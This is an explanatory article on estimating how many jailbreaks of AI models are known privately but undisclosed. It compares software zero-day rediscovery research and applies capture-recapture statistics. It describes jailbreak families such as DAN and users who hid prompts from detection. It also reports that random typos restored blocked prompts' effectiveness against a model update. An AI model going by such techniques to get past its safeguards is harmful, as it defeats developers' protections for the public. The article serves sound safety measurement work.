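# Estimating how many AI jailbreaks are known privately but not disclosed

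## Jailbreaks, zero-days and what counts as undisclosed

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to produce output that its safeguards are meant to block. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse some requests, such as those for malware or for help with a chemical weapon. A jailbreak puts such a request into a form that the model answers. People have swapped jailbreaks online since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Some people who find jailbreaks publish them, while others report them to the developer, keep them to themselves, share them with a small circle or sell them.

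The number of privately known jailbreaks matters to anyone judging how safe a model is, because a developer can only fix what it knows about, but nobody can look that number up. Software security researchers have faced the same difficulty for decades with secret flaws in browsers, phones and operating systems. They make indirect estimates from how often two people find the same flaw, how long a flaw stays secret and what buyers pay. Whether those methods carry over to jailbreaks depends a good deal on how one defines and counts jailbreaks.

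### Safeguards, flaws and the people who trade in them

Training a model to refuse is the older kind of safeguard. Developers now add safety classifiers, separate AI systems that check the model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous ones. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how this works for Claude Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave Mythos 5 only to a few trusted partners and released Fable 5 to everyone, with stronger safeguards. Because classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content, Anthropic set them to block many requests that are probably harmless, a buffer it calls the safety margin. A jailbreak of Fable 5 therefore has to get past both the classifiers and the model's training. Anthropic also reviews past use for patterns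 of misuse.

The terms for secret weaknesses come from software. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) defines a vulnerability as a flaw or feature in code that lets a third party manipulate the computer running it. The developer repairs it with a patch. A zero-day is a software flaw for which nobody has publicly released a fix, so called because defenders have had zero days to repair it. An exploit is working code or a working procedure that takes advantage of a flaw. Turning a flaw into an exploit can take a lot of work. An intelligence agency may have the engineers to combine several weak flaws into one working exploit, while a less capable group has to wait for a flaw it can use at once. Jailbreaks usually require less of this work, because a prompt that works is already an exploit.

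Someone who finds a flaw can sell it to several kinds of buyer. Bug bounty programmes pay outsiders for reporting flaws to the organisation that can fix them. Brokers buy zero-day exploits and resell them, usually to governments. Criminal groups buy as well, and Herr and colleagues write that malicious buyers will almost always pay more than the software's maker.

The same authors point out that knowledge of a flaw is what economists call non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's having it does not stop another from having it too. This applies directly to jailbreaks. A finder never knows whether they are the only one, so the number of secrets and the number of people who hold them are separate counts. If ten people have each worked out the same jailbreak and told nobody, the developer faces one unknown jailbreak but ten people who might use it.

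### Found by nobody, known privately, reported, public

At any moment, a jailbreak that works on a given model is in one of four states: (1) nobody has found it; (2) at least one outsider knows it, but the developer and the public do not; (3) someone has reported it to the developer, but no one has published it; or (4) it is public. The private stock is all the jailbreaks in the second state that work on a current model.

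The number of jailbreaks that nobody has found may well be enormous. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, describe the space of possible attacks as combinatorial: a single strategy has many surface forms, and nobody could list them all. Anthropic thinks it probably impossible to make any model fully robust. A reader might pass from there to the thought that a great many secret jailbreaks must exist, but the step does not hold. A jailbreak becomes a private one when somebody looks for it, finds it and keeps quiet, and none of those three things follows from its being there to find. Two models could have equally many unfound jailbreaks and very unequal private stocks, if a thousand people attack one of them and three attack the other. (The size of the unfound pool does bear on how often two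 searchers hit on the same thing, which is a separate matter.)

There is a little direct evidence of private knowledge. For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected jailbreak prompts that ordinary users had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, on prompt-sharing websites and on Discord, a chat service whose groups people join by invitation link. Prompts mostly appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites 23 days later on average. One family of prompts, which the researchers named "Anarchy", took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit and 109 days to reach the websites. In the Discord comments, users explicitly asked others not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection.

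This is good evidence that people hoard jailbreaks, but it can't support a reliable estimate of how many. The researchers found the Discord groups through a public directory that OpenAI employees could also have used, so "Anarchy" was at most half secret. They could measure its delay only because the prompts eventually leaked. Data of this kind misses groups that never leak their prompts or never list themselves in a directory.

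Reporting a technique removes it from the private stock, even if the public never hears of it. Anthropic runs a submission programme for Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform that handles flaw reports for companies. In a follow-up post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic distinguishes techniques that are already public from those that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, and treats the confidential ones as the hardest for an attacker to obtain. Some of the material that testers hold back is also outside the private stock. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, keeps the attack set for its jailbreak benchmark confidential, but Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) explain in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that they took all the attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. Most of the attacks in the set are therefore not secret.

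The borders between the states are blurred in practice. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), treats the spread of a jailbreak as a scale. At one end, a single sophisticated team knows the jailbreak. Further along, moderately capable groups share methods, then someone openly publishes the technique, and finally someone publishes a ready-made prompt. A technique that a researcher has described only in general terms, without a usable prompt, is public in one sense but still takes work to reproduce.

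Reporting can also be partial. In June 2026, during the dispute in which Fable 5 went offline, Anthropic complained that the US government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a potential narrow jailbreak. Anthropic knew that the jailbreak existed and roughly what it did. A workable rule is to count a jailbreak as reported once the developer has enough information to reproduce it, because until then the developer cannot build or test a fix. By that rule, the jailbreak was still private for as long as Anthropic had only the verbal account.

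A technique can also leave the private stock without the finder knowing. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, partly to research jailbreaks. A developer searching its own records may find a technique that nobody reported, and the person using it learns of this only when it stops working, and perhaps not even then.

### Prompts, techniques and families

A software flaw usually sits in a particular part of the code, and patching that part removes it. Herr and colleagues allow that a closely related flaw may be similar enough to count as the same one, but two engineers who disagree can check the code. The weakness behind a jailbreak is harder to locate. A model learns from examples where the line between acceptable and unacceptable requests runs, and it learns the line only approximately. The weakness is the error in that approximation, which is spread over billions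 of numerical parameters. No one can point to the faulty one, and no repair removes the error while leaving everything else unchanged. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that software flaws are generally easier to discover and patch.

So when someone says that a model has a hundred jailbreaks, it is unclear what they are counting. In the collection that Shen and colleagues gathered, the total depends heavily on what counts as a separate jailbreak. They extracted 15,140 prompts from 14 sources, of which 1,405 were jailbreak prompts, shared by 803 user accounts. Many of the 1,405 were near-copies of one another. The researchers compared every pair by edit distance, a measure of how many characters one must change to turn one text into the other, and linked any two prompts that scored above 0.5 on a similarity scale. A network clustering algorithm then sorted the linked prompts into 131 groups.

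About nine in ten of the 131 groups held fewer than nine prompts. A group of that size typically came from two accounts on two sites and lasted 42 days. On average, the other 11 spanned seven sources and 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. The best-known group descended from a prompt called DAN, for "do anything now", which users copied and amended for most of 2023.

The figure of 131 groups depends on the similarity threshold. The researchers tried three other clustering algorithms and got 127, 130 and 140, but all four used the same threshold, and changing it would shift the count by much more than changing the algorithm did. The groups are also based on wording, because edit distance measures differences in text. Two prompts that use the same trick in entirely different words end up in separate groups, while a copied prompt that someone has improved with a second trick stays in the original's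 group. The count is the best available illustration of how much removing copies reduces the number of prompts, but only a rough guide to the number of distinct methods.

Classifying jailbreaks by method gives far smaller numbers. The MLCommons scheme sorts single-message attacks into 17 mechanisms, grouped into eight categories and four families, and assigns each attack to exactly one mechanism. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) uses seven families. It reports on a red-teaming contest, in which participants were authorised to try to defeat a system's safeguards in order to find weaknesses. One family, impersonation and fictional scenarios, accounted for 696 of the contest's dialogues, or 51%. The paper's scheme also has a category for people who succeeded by simply asking, without using any technique.

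Under the MLCommons scheme, the 1,405 prompts could fall into at most 17 categories, or four at the top level. The count can therefore shrink by a factor of about 350 with no change in the facts. Neither extreme is useful for estimating the private stock. A person with a script can produce thousands of rewordings in an afternoon, so a count of prompts mainly measures how many variants people produce. A count of families would put the private stock near zero however many working methods people are hiding, because research papers have already described the broad families and almost any secret jailbreak belongs to one of them.

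### Counting by what one fix blocks

The most useful unit is the technique, which lies between the two. A technique is a method that many individual prompts can carry out and that one fix would largely block, so it is the closest thing jailbreaks have to a software flaw with its patch. Counting techniques also suits the purpose of the estimate. A report gives a developer the chance to build a fix, and if that fix stops ten thousand prompts at once, someone who kept all ten thousand private was withholding one technique.

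Anthropic's handling of a jailbreak in June 2026 shows the unit working as intended. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities it should have declined to look for. Anthropic responded to this one report with one fix, an improved classifier trained against the behaviour in the report, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

Sometimes, though, one fix disables many methods at once. Shen and colleagues tested 55 prompts, five from each of their 11 large groups, on three dated versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. The average success rate was 0.685 on the March 2023 version and 0.671 on the June version. On the November version it was 0.103, and 39 of the 55 prompts worked less than a tenth of the time. With five prompts to a group, those 39 must have come from at least eight groups. The November version also refused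 to add one and one when the question was placed inside one of the disabled prompts. The researchers guessed that OpenAI had installed an unannounced safeguard that reacted to the surrounding prompt. If that is right, at least eight groups that look like separate methods to a reader were close to a single technique for the purposes of that fix.

The same fix was shallow, however, because the disabled prompts regained much of their effectiveness when the researchers changed their wording. The most effective prompt on the November version succeeded 0.477 of the time as written, and after random typing errors in a tenth of the words the best result was 0.857. The November update therefore blocked the known prompts but left the methods partly effective. "Largely block" has to mean that a fix holds up against ordinary rewording, and the update falls short of that standard for at least some of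 the prompts. Whoever applies the definition will have to test for this, because a developer that says it has fixed something may mean only the prompts.

The definition is hard to apply to two other kinds of jailbreak that Anthropic recognizes. The first kind exploits a fundamental capability of the model and would take a long time to patch. Until a fix exists, one can only guess what it would block. The second kind becomes materially worse when combined with other open findings, which makes the count ambiguous. Two weak techniques that do damage only together might be one item or two, and a fix to either might stop both.

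A developer can nearly always block more jailbreaks by accepting more false alarms. The classifier that Anthropic trained after Amazon's report, for example, also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A company willing to accept enough false alarms could stop almost every cybersecurity jailbreak with one crude fix, by refusing to discuss security. How much "one fix" covers is therefore partly a commercial decision, and the unit makes sense only for fixes that a developer would be willing to ship.

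These problems don't rule out an estimate. Any estimate of the number of techniques is uncertain, even before statistical error, because it depends on what counts as one technique. The GPT-3.5 case suggests that this uncertainty could be a factor of several, which is much better than a factor of 350.

### Minor, narrow and universal

Jailbreaks also differ in scope. Anthropic sorts jailbreaks of Fable 5 into three grades by how far they get past the classifiers. A minor jailbreak gets a response that the classifiers would normally block, but only from within the safety margin, or sometimes from the ambiguous area just beyond it, so the answer is unlikely to hurt anyone. A narrow harmful jailbreak elicits a specific dangerous behaviour. Anthropic rates most of these as low to moderate in severity because an attacker can do only that one thing. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that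 unblocks a whole class of prohibited requests.

CNAS uses "universal" a little more broadly, for added text that gets a model to give prohibited answers to many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields. Its example is DAN, which once got ChatGPT to answer questions about hacking, weapons and sex. A technique that unlocked all of Fable 5's hacking abilities but nothing in biology would be universal in Anthropic's sense. CNAS would place it in the middle of its scale, which runs from a single prompt, through many prompts in one domain, to many prompts across several domains. Anthropic's usage is more practical for counting because classifiers and fixes usually cover one domain at a time.

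Anthropic expects many minor jailbreaks of its models and some narrow harmful ones. On 30 June 2026, it also wrote that no one had discovered a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. But Anthropic can only know about jailbreaks that are public or have been reported to it, so its statement is weak evidence about whether anyone holds one privately. It does indicate that the red-teamers working with Anthropic had not yet found one.

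Who should grade a jailbreak's severity is also open to dispute. Anthropic classed the Amazon finding as minor, arguing that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the one piece of attack code involved. That argument is reasonable and can be checked, but Anthropic made it when its product had been off the market for over two weeks, and CNAS had described the severity as contested four days earlier. Since minor jailbreaks are likely to far outnumber the rest, a single total would mostly count findings that matter little. An estimate of privately known jailbreaks therefore needs to count each grade separately. Universal jailbreaks are the most important to estimate, but they are also the rarest and so the hardest to estimate well.

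### Which model, and on what date

Counting "jailbreaks of ChatGPT" requires specifying a model version, the safeguards in force around it and a date, because a technique that works against one version or set of safeguards may not work against another. The drop from 0.671 to 0.103 occurred between versions less than five months apart that shared a product name. Anthropic changed Fable 5's classifiers within three weeks of launch while the underlying model stayed the same.

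The choice of model also matters because a technique that works on one model may also work on others. Five of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Adding up the privately known jailbreaks for each model would count such a technique once per model. But success on one model is weak evidence of success on another. When Maple and colleagues ran the MLCommons benchmark on eight models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one, but three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. The researchers are unsure why. Those models may be robust, may have failed to understand the disguised requests, or may have reacted to the disguise. The 11.08% rate also matters because attackers have less need to find a jailbreak when a model answers a ninth of prohibited requests without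 one.

The date affects the severity of undisclosed jailbreaks as well as their number. To explain its proposed severity scale, Anthropic describes a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a very serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been grave that month, when no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak with the same output would score zero. A private stock of jailbreaks can lose most of its danger this way even if nobody reports or fixes any of them.

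Models with downloadable weights do not belong in the count. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and some developers publish them so that anyone can run the model on their own machines. A person who has the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing, and can leave out any classifier the developer recommends. They may still use a jailbreak for convenience, but a secret one gives them little they could not get otherwise. Disclosure is also much less useful because, as Maple and colleagues observe, such models "cannot be centrally patched". The developer may repair the next release, but the copies people have already downloaded stay as they are. A unit of counting based on what one fix blocks therefore cannot be applied to these models.

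Research on downloadable models is still useful, and much of the published work depends on them because they are easy to test at scale. All eight systems in the MLCommons benchmark are downloadable. A company may offer such a model through its own website, behind its own classifiers, and someone can jailbreak that service and report it like any other. Fixing the jailbreak would protect the website but would not stop an attacker who downloads the model, so a count of private jailbreaks for the service would be a poor measure of what people can get the model to do.

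## How often software flaws are found twice

If other people soon find a secret jailbreak independently, keeping it secret delays the developer's fix and does little to limit who has the technique. Secrecy limits access more effectively when others rarely find it. How often people find the same jailbreaks also affects how many are known privately in total. A hundred people who each hide five techniques might have nearly five hundred different ones between them, or only a few dozen if they keep finding the same ones.

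The rediscovery rate is the share of known flaws that a second, independent party also finds over a stated period. In software, two policy disputes depend on it. In 2004 Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, argued that programs contain so many flaws that two people will seldom find the same one. If so, hunting for flaws and publishing them does more harm than good, because each patch alerts attackers to a flaw they would not have found. The other dispute is over whether governments should report flaws to the software's maker or keep them secret and use them to break into computers. In the United States, several agencies decide this jointly through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Keeping a flaw secret is easier to defend if nobody else is likely to find it.

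### Duplicate reports in vendors' records

Nobody can observe discovery directly, so researchers count reports. Sometimes a second person reports a flaw while the company is still working on a patch, and some companies record these duplicate reports.

In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Ozment tested Rescorla's claim against Microsoft's security bulletins for the previous three years. Of the 182 flaws for which the bulletins credited a finder, 14 (7.69%) had each been found separately by two or three people. Microsoft sometimes credits people who worked together, so Ozment counted a pair only if at least one of the two had said, in a public report or by email, that the find was independent. The true rate was probably higher, because Microsoft usually finished a patch within three months, which left little time for a second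 report, and it may not have credited every later finder. Even 7.69% was enough to show that Rescorla could not treat rediscovery as negligible.

In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013) studied three years of the Chrome and Firefox bug bounty programmes to find out whether they were worth the money. The programmes had paid 501 and 190 bounties respectively. On average, other people had also discovered about 4.6% of the Chrome flaws, and anecdotal evidence suggested a similar rate for Firefox.

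In 2017, Herr and colleagues assembled a much larger set of 2,679 flaws in four pieces of software. They included only flaws that the vendors rated high or critical, except in the encryption library OpenSSL, where they also included medium ones. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it, even if one was the vendor's own staff. Overall, 12.7% of the flaws were rediscovered. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android.

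Two of 57 OpenSSL flaws (3.5%) were recorded as found twice, but the sample is small and OpenSSL's records are poor. For example, a Google engineer and a Finnish security firm independently found Heartbleed, a very serious OpenSSL flaw, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's list credits only the engineer.

These rates come from the revision of October 2017. The July original gave higher rates of 17.1% for Firefox and 13.8% for Chrome, where 468 of 3,397 records had duplicates. CyberSecPolitics (2017), a security blog, objected the same month that two merged records in the Chrome database do not amount to a rediscovery. The objection was sound, because many of the supposed duplicates came from one person reporting a bug twice or from ClusterFuzz, Google's automatic testing system, reporting the same bug more than once.

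Herr and colleagues then went through the Chrome duplicates by hand and kept only those from two different parties. They also restricted the count to Chrome's stable release, the version most people use. They still counted matches between ClusterFuzz and an outsider, reasoning that attackers can run similar tools. The Chrome and Firefox rates each fell by about three percentage points.

The revision also dropped a passage about intelligence agencies. In July, Herr and colleagues applied their rediscovery rates to an outside estimate of how many flaws the US National Security Agency (NSA) holds. They suggested that rediscovery of flaws the government keeps secret might account for up to a third of the zero-days that defenders detect in use each year. By October, they conceded that no public research shows what kind of flaws an agency keeps, so nobody can tell whether a rate from Chrome applies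 to those flaws.

Herr and colleagues' only limited evidence about hidden flaws comes from the NSA hacking tools leaked by a group called the Shadow Brokers. Of five serious flaws in the leak, one (20%) had already been discovered and used by someone else, and the vendor had patched it. Such a small sample may not resemble the rest of the agency's stock. Applying the duplicate rate for reported jailbreaks to hidden ones repeats an inference that Herr and colleagues withdrew for software flaws.

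*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023), the largest study of duplicates, gives slightly lower figures for browsers and shows how much they vary. It covers flaws of every severity, with 21,453 distinct flaws in Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and 4,804 in Firefox. It counts a duplicate as a rediscovery if a different person submitted it. In stable releases, people rediscovered 8.63% of the Chromium flaws and 9.27% of the Firefox ones.

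In development releases, which mainly testers use, the rates were 4.26% and 12.37%. The low Chromium rate does not mean that those flaws were hard to find, because fewer people were looking and they had less time. Only 198 outsiders had reported flaws in Chromium's development releases, compared with 1,297 for its stable releases, and Google fixed the development flaws in 12 days on average, compared with 81 days for the stable ones.

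Rates also differed by type of flaw and by part of the browser. People rediscovered permission errors most often in Chromium, and errors in converting one type of data to another most often in Firefox. An overall rate is therefore an average over flaws that are easy and hard to find, and it can change when the mixture changes. The timing of second reports is consistent with this, as they were most frequent in the first few days and then tailed off slowly. Atefi and colleagues infer that there is a limited pool of flaws that people find quickly, while others may stay hidden for a long time.

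### A real private stockpile

Those studies include only flaws that somebody chose to report. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) uses data closer to the stock of privately held flaws. A group of exploit developers, referred to as BUSBY, gave the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation, data on more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. Ablon and Bogart think the collection is fairly representative of what a sophisticated state might hold.

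They measured how quickly outsiders found the same flaws as the group. They divided the 14 years into equal intervals and, at the end of each, calculated the share of the group's stock that someone else had found and made public. They then removed those flaws before the next interval, as a sensible owner would. The median share was 5.76% with one-year intervals and 0.87% with 90-day intervals. When they removed nothing and treated the 14 years as a single interval, the share was about 40%.

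The yearly figure varied widely. Its standard deviation across years was 6.79 percentage points, more than the median, so the group must have lost a much larger share of its flaws in some years than in others. An owner who planned on losing one flaw in seventeen every year would sometimes have lost far more.

### Why a stockpile and a bounty give different rates

Herr and colleagues called the gap between their results and RAND's striking. It is widest in the early months:

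| Study | Software | Within 1 month | Within 3 months | Within 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herr and colleagues | Android | 13.9% | 20.2% | 21.9% |
| Herr and colleagues | Chrome | 6.9% | 9.5% | 10.2% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Private stock, mixed software | 0% | 0.87% | 5.76% |

The Chrome rate is about eleven times RAND's at three months but less than twice RAND's at a year. Some of the early gap comes from how each study dates a second find. A find enters a vendor's records on the day somebody reports it, but it enters RAND's data only when it becomes public, often with a patch. If someone found one of BUSBY's flaws and reported it to the vendor in the second month, the find might not appear in RAND's data until the fifth.

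The observation periods also differ. Duplicate reports stop once a vendor announces a fix, because nobody gains anything by reporting the flaw again, so the yearly rates for Chrome and Android cover only the weeks or months before the patch. Google took 81 days on average to fix a flaw in the stable Chromium release. If second finds continued at the pace implied by 8.63% in 81 days, about a third of the flaws would have a second finder within a year. That estimate is too high, because the pace falls after the first days, but the rate for a flaw left open all year is probably well above 8.63%. The flaws in RAND's stockpile did stay open, so correcting for the period widens the gap between the stockpile and bounty rates.

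The better explanation is that the two kinds of study cover different flaws and different people. A vendor's records contain flaws found by people who report them. Flaws that are easy to find appear there most often, and a second person is also most likely to find them. BUSBY, by contrast, kept flaws that it could turn into working exploits and that the public did not yet know. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private and public searchers look for different things and use different methods. Fuzzing, which feeds a program junk input until it crashes, often finds different flaws than a person reading the code does.

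Atefi and colleagues compared 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had exploited with the flaws that outsiders had reported. The exploited flaws were more severe and more often affected stable releases. The samples are small, but they don't support the idea that bounty hunters and attackers draw at random from the same pool of flaws.

The evidence is mixed on whether severe flaws are rediscovered more often. The bounty platform Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that people rediscovered 16.9% of its most severe flaws, 28.1% of those in the second tier and 25.8% of those in the third. Atefi and colleagues found that critical flaws in the browsers were rediscovered more often than the rest, and that low-severity flaws in both browsers were rediscovered more often than moderate ones. Their explanation is that high bounties draw more people to severe flaws, while minor flaws may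 be easy to find. Severity could then raise or lower the rate, depending on whether the extra effort people put into finding severe flaws outweighs the extra difficulty of finding them.

Neither kind of study counts a second finder who stays silent. Vendors' records include only people who reported a flaw, and RAND counted a collision only if the flaw had been published. If a criminal group and an intelligence agency had both secretly held one of BUSBY's flaws for years, RAND would have counted it as undiscovered by anyone else. All these rates therefore probably understate how often someone else knows about a flaw. None of the studies measured the overlap between two secret collections, which determines whether the hundred people in the opening example hold five hundred different techniques or a few dozen.

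### When finders use the same AI models

The browser data end in September 2022, before AI models could find serious flaws by themselves. Maintainers of large open-source projects now say duplicate reports have become a burden. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) quotes Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, on "enormous duplication" in the project's security reports, which he attributes to different people using the same tools. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) gives the same cause for duplicates at curl, the data-transfer program he leads.

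In Openwall's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a mailing-list discussion among security specialists, one participant doubted that duplicates are so common, having sent about a dozen flaws to a major project without hearing that any was a duplicate. Another replied that overwhelmed maintainers may no longer answer, and that a flaw with duplicate reports may be "already quasi-public". Torvalds and Stenberg see far more reports than any one sender, so their accounts deserve more weight, but neither gives a rate of duplication.

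Experiments do give rediscovery rates, which are high when the same model searches twice. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) ran several models twice over the same code. GLM-5.3 found 127 confirmed flaws in one run and 115 in the other, with 82 in common, so the second run found 65% of the flaws from the first. Across the models, flaws found in both runs made up 35% to 83% of all those found in either.

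Obvious flaws are much more likely to be found twice. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) repeated each AI model's scan five times and compared the results with those of Snyk's conventional code scanner. Of the 158 findings that the models shared with the scanner, 134 appeared in all five runs. Only 14% of the models' additional findings did, and about half appeared just once. Some of these are presumably false alarms, which would not be expected to recur. Still, the pattern resembles the one in the browser data, where everyone finds the easy flaws and finding the rest depends on luck.

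Different models find fewer flaws in common. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a test in which the security vendor Echo had three leading models search three open-source projects with the same procedure. Of the 121 distinct potential issues they produced, one was found by all three models, 20 by two models, and each of the other 100 by only one.

This is considerable overlap by the standards of the older studies, although the headline makes it sound like almost none. The three models made 143 finds, counting each model's copy of a shared issue separately. A particular second model had also found about 16% of any one model's finds, and at least one of the other two had found 30%. The stable Chromium rate was 8.63%, with more than a thousand outsiders reporting flaws over the years and an average of 81 days to catch each one. The comparison is rough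 because Echo's issues are potential flaws and the test was small.

Overlap also grows with repeated searches. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether cheaper models could rediscover publicly catalogued flaws that AI had found. Repeated runs together found most of the flaws, but no single run did. Extra runs helped, and spreading them across different models helped more, because the models missed different flaws. There were 21 flaws that every model found and 11 that none did. The benchmark gave each model the files containing the flaw, so the models skipped much of the work of a real search.

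The number of searchers is growing too. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, reports that 70% of the credits in recent public vulnerability records went to people who had never been credited before. That share had fallen to 51% in 2025. Searching has also become cheap. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), a downloadable DeepSeek model found 19 distinct flaws at about $11 each. With more people running a handful of models over the same code, flaws those models can find should be rediscovered more often than in 2017.

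None of the 2026 studies tracked one vendor's duplicate rate before and after AI search, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The increase probably does not apply to every flaw. Someone with a stronger model than the public has, or an unusual way of using it, can find flaws that nobody else finds for a while. When a comparable model becomes widely available, many people may find those flaws at about the same time.

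### Would jailbreak finders collide more often?

Ozment listed several reasons why people rediscover software flaws: they use similar tools, the part of a product worth attacking is small, news of a new class of flaw prompts people to look for examples, and a new product has obvious flaws that many users notice. All of these apply to jailbreaks. Many people try to jailbreak a new model on the day it comes out, and most of them have read the same papers and forum posts. The many variants of the DAN prompt show how much of the searching consists of adapting other people's published work.

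Such finds are not strictly independent. Herr and colleagues had the same worry about software, because researchers watch where well-known colleagues are finding flaws and look there too. A statistician would want to exclude finds that came from the same forum post, but they matter as much as independent ones to someone deciding whether a secret is safe.

Counting jailbreaks by technique also raises the rate at which they are found twice. A technique covers many wordings and is broader than a typical software flaw, so two people are more likely to find the same one. If jailbreaks were counted by exact wording, two people would almost never find the same one unless someone had copied.

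Text-only access has mixed effects on how often people find the same jailbreak. Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a chatbot through the same text interface, without reading code or setting up a laboratory, so there are more potential finders than for a flaw in a phone's operating system. But a refusal gives little information about what to try next, whereas a software crash helps everyone who triggers it find the same faulty code. People who cannot see what is happening inside the model may therefore search in different directions, which could offset the effect of having more searchers.

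Automated search should raise the rate of rediscovery for techniques that common tools can reach, because people who run the same attack program, or ask the same model to write their prompts, will tend to find the same methods. The repeated runs of GLM-5.3 suggest that the overlap would be far from complete, even with the same tools and target. Someone who builds a private tool, or pays for much more computing than others do, would duplicate other people's finds less often.

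Frequent changes to the safeguards could instead keep the recorded rate of rediscovery low even if people were quickly finding the same techniques, as with the flaws in Chromium development releases that Google patched in 12 days. Anthropic altered Fable 5's classifiers within three weeks of launch, and a technique that stops working after three weeks leaves little time for a second person to find it.

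Minor and narrow jailbreaks are likely to be rediscovered at a rate above the browsers' 9% to 14%, because many people look for them, those people read the same material, and a single jailbreak is defined broadly. A rate above Android's 21.9% would not be surprising. Universal jailbreaks of a well-defended model take skill and persistence, so fewer people can find them, and those who do may use their own methods. These finders resemble BUSBY more than a bounty crowd, so RAND's 5.76% a year is a better starting point, though published techniques and shared AI tools could push the rate well above it.

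## Estimating hidden jailbreaks from duplicate finds

An analyst can also estimate the total number of jailbreak techniques from duplicate finds, using capture–recapture, a statistical method that estimates a population's size from the overlap between independent samples. Ecologists use it for animals they cannot count directly. For example, they catch some fish in a lake, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If a fifth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish in the lake. A jailbreak technique that two people find separately is equivalent to a marked fish in the second catch.

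### Two teams and their overlap

Suppose two teams attack the same model without talking to each other. Team A finds n₁ techniques, team B finds n₂, and m techniques are on both lists. Let N be the unknown number of techniques that teams like these could find. Team A has found a share n₁/N of them. If team B is just as likely to hit on a technique that team A has as on one that it lacks, then team A's techniques should make up the same share of team B's list, and that share is m/n₂. Setting n₁/N equal to m/n₂ and solving for N gives:

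N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose team A finds 40 techniques, team B finds 30, and 6 are on both lists. Team A found 6 of team B's 30, or 20%, so its own 40 should be about 20% of the total. The formula gives an estimated total of 40 × 30 / 6 = 200. Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 6 = 64 different techniques, which leaves an estimated 136 that neither has found.

The estimate depends heavily on the number of matches. Five matches would give 240, and seven would give 171. Chapman's correction, commonly used for small samples, lowers the estimate to 181, with a 95% interval of about 80 to 280. Even if every assumption held, two teams of this size would learn only that they had probably missed between a handful and a couple of hundred techniques.

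### A single queue of reports

Most bounty programmes have one queue of reports and no matched teams, so they can use the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. It estimates the chance that the next report will describe a previously unreported technique by dividing the number of techniques reported exactly once, f₁, by the number of reports, n.

Suppose a programme has received 100 reports of 50 distinct techniques. People reported 30 of them once, 10 twice and the other 10 an average of five times each. The probability that the next report describes a new technique is therefore about 30/100, or 0.30. If we set aside each report in turn and look for its technique among the other 99, we find no match for 30 of the reports. Each of those 30 would have been new had it arrived last, so the next report should be new about as often.

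The Chao1 estimate, named after the statistician Anne Chao, turns the same counts into a minimum for the total. If S is the number of distinct techniques so far and f₂ the number reported exactly twice, the total is at least:

S + f₁² / (2 f₂)

In the invented case this is 50 + 900/20 = 95, so at least 45 techniques are still missing. The formula comes from assuming that people report each technique the same number of times on average, λ. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, the expected number of techniques is then N × e^(−λ) with no reports, N × λ × e^(−λ) with one and N × (λ²/2) × e^(−λ) with two. Squaring the number with one report and dividing by twice the number with two gives the number with none. If some techniques are harder to find than others, more go unreported than the formula predicts, which is why Chao1 is a lower bound.

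The figures 0.30 and 45 are consistent. There is a 30% chance that the next report describes one of the missing techniques, so if 45 are missing, their chances average just under 0.7% each. Ten popular techniques account for half of all reports.

Both estimates have sampling error. The usual formula for Chao1's error gives a range of about 68 to 165 for the minimum of 95. For Good–Turing, a standard approximation gives a range of 0.17 to 0.43. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which applies the Good–Turing estimate to facts that occur only once in a model's training data, gives a stricter guarantee. With 100 reports, that guarantee allows an error of up to 0.52 in either direction at 95% confidence, which is too wide to be useful. With 10,000 reports, the margin shrinks to 0.05, but no jailbreak programme is known to have close to that many.

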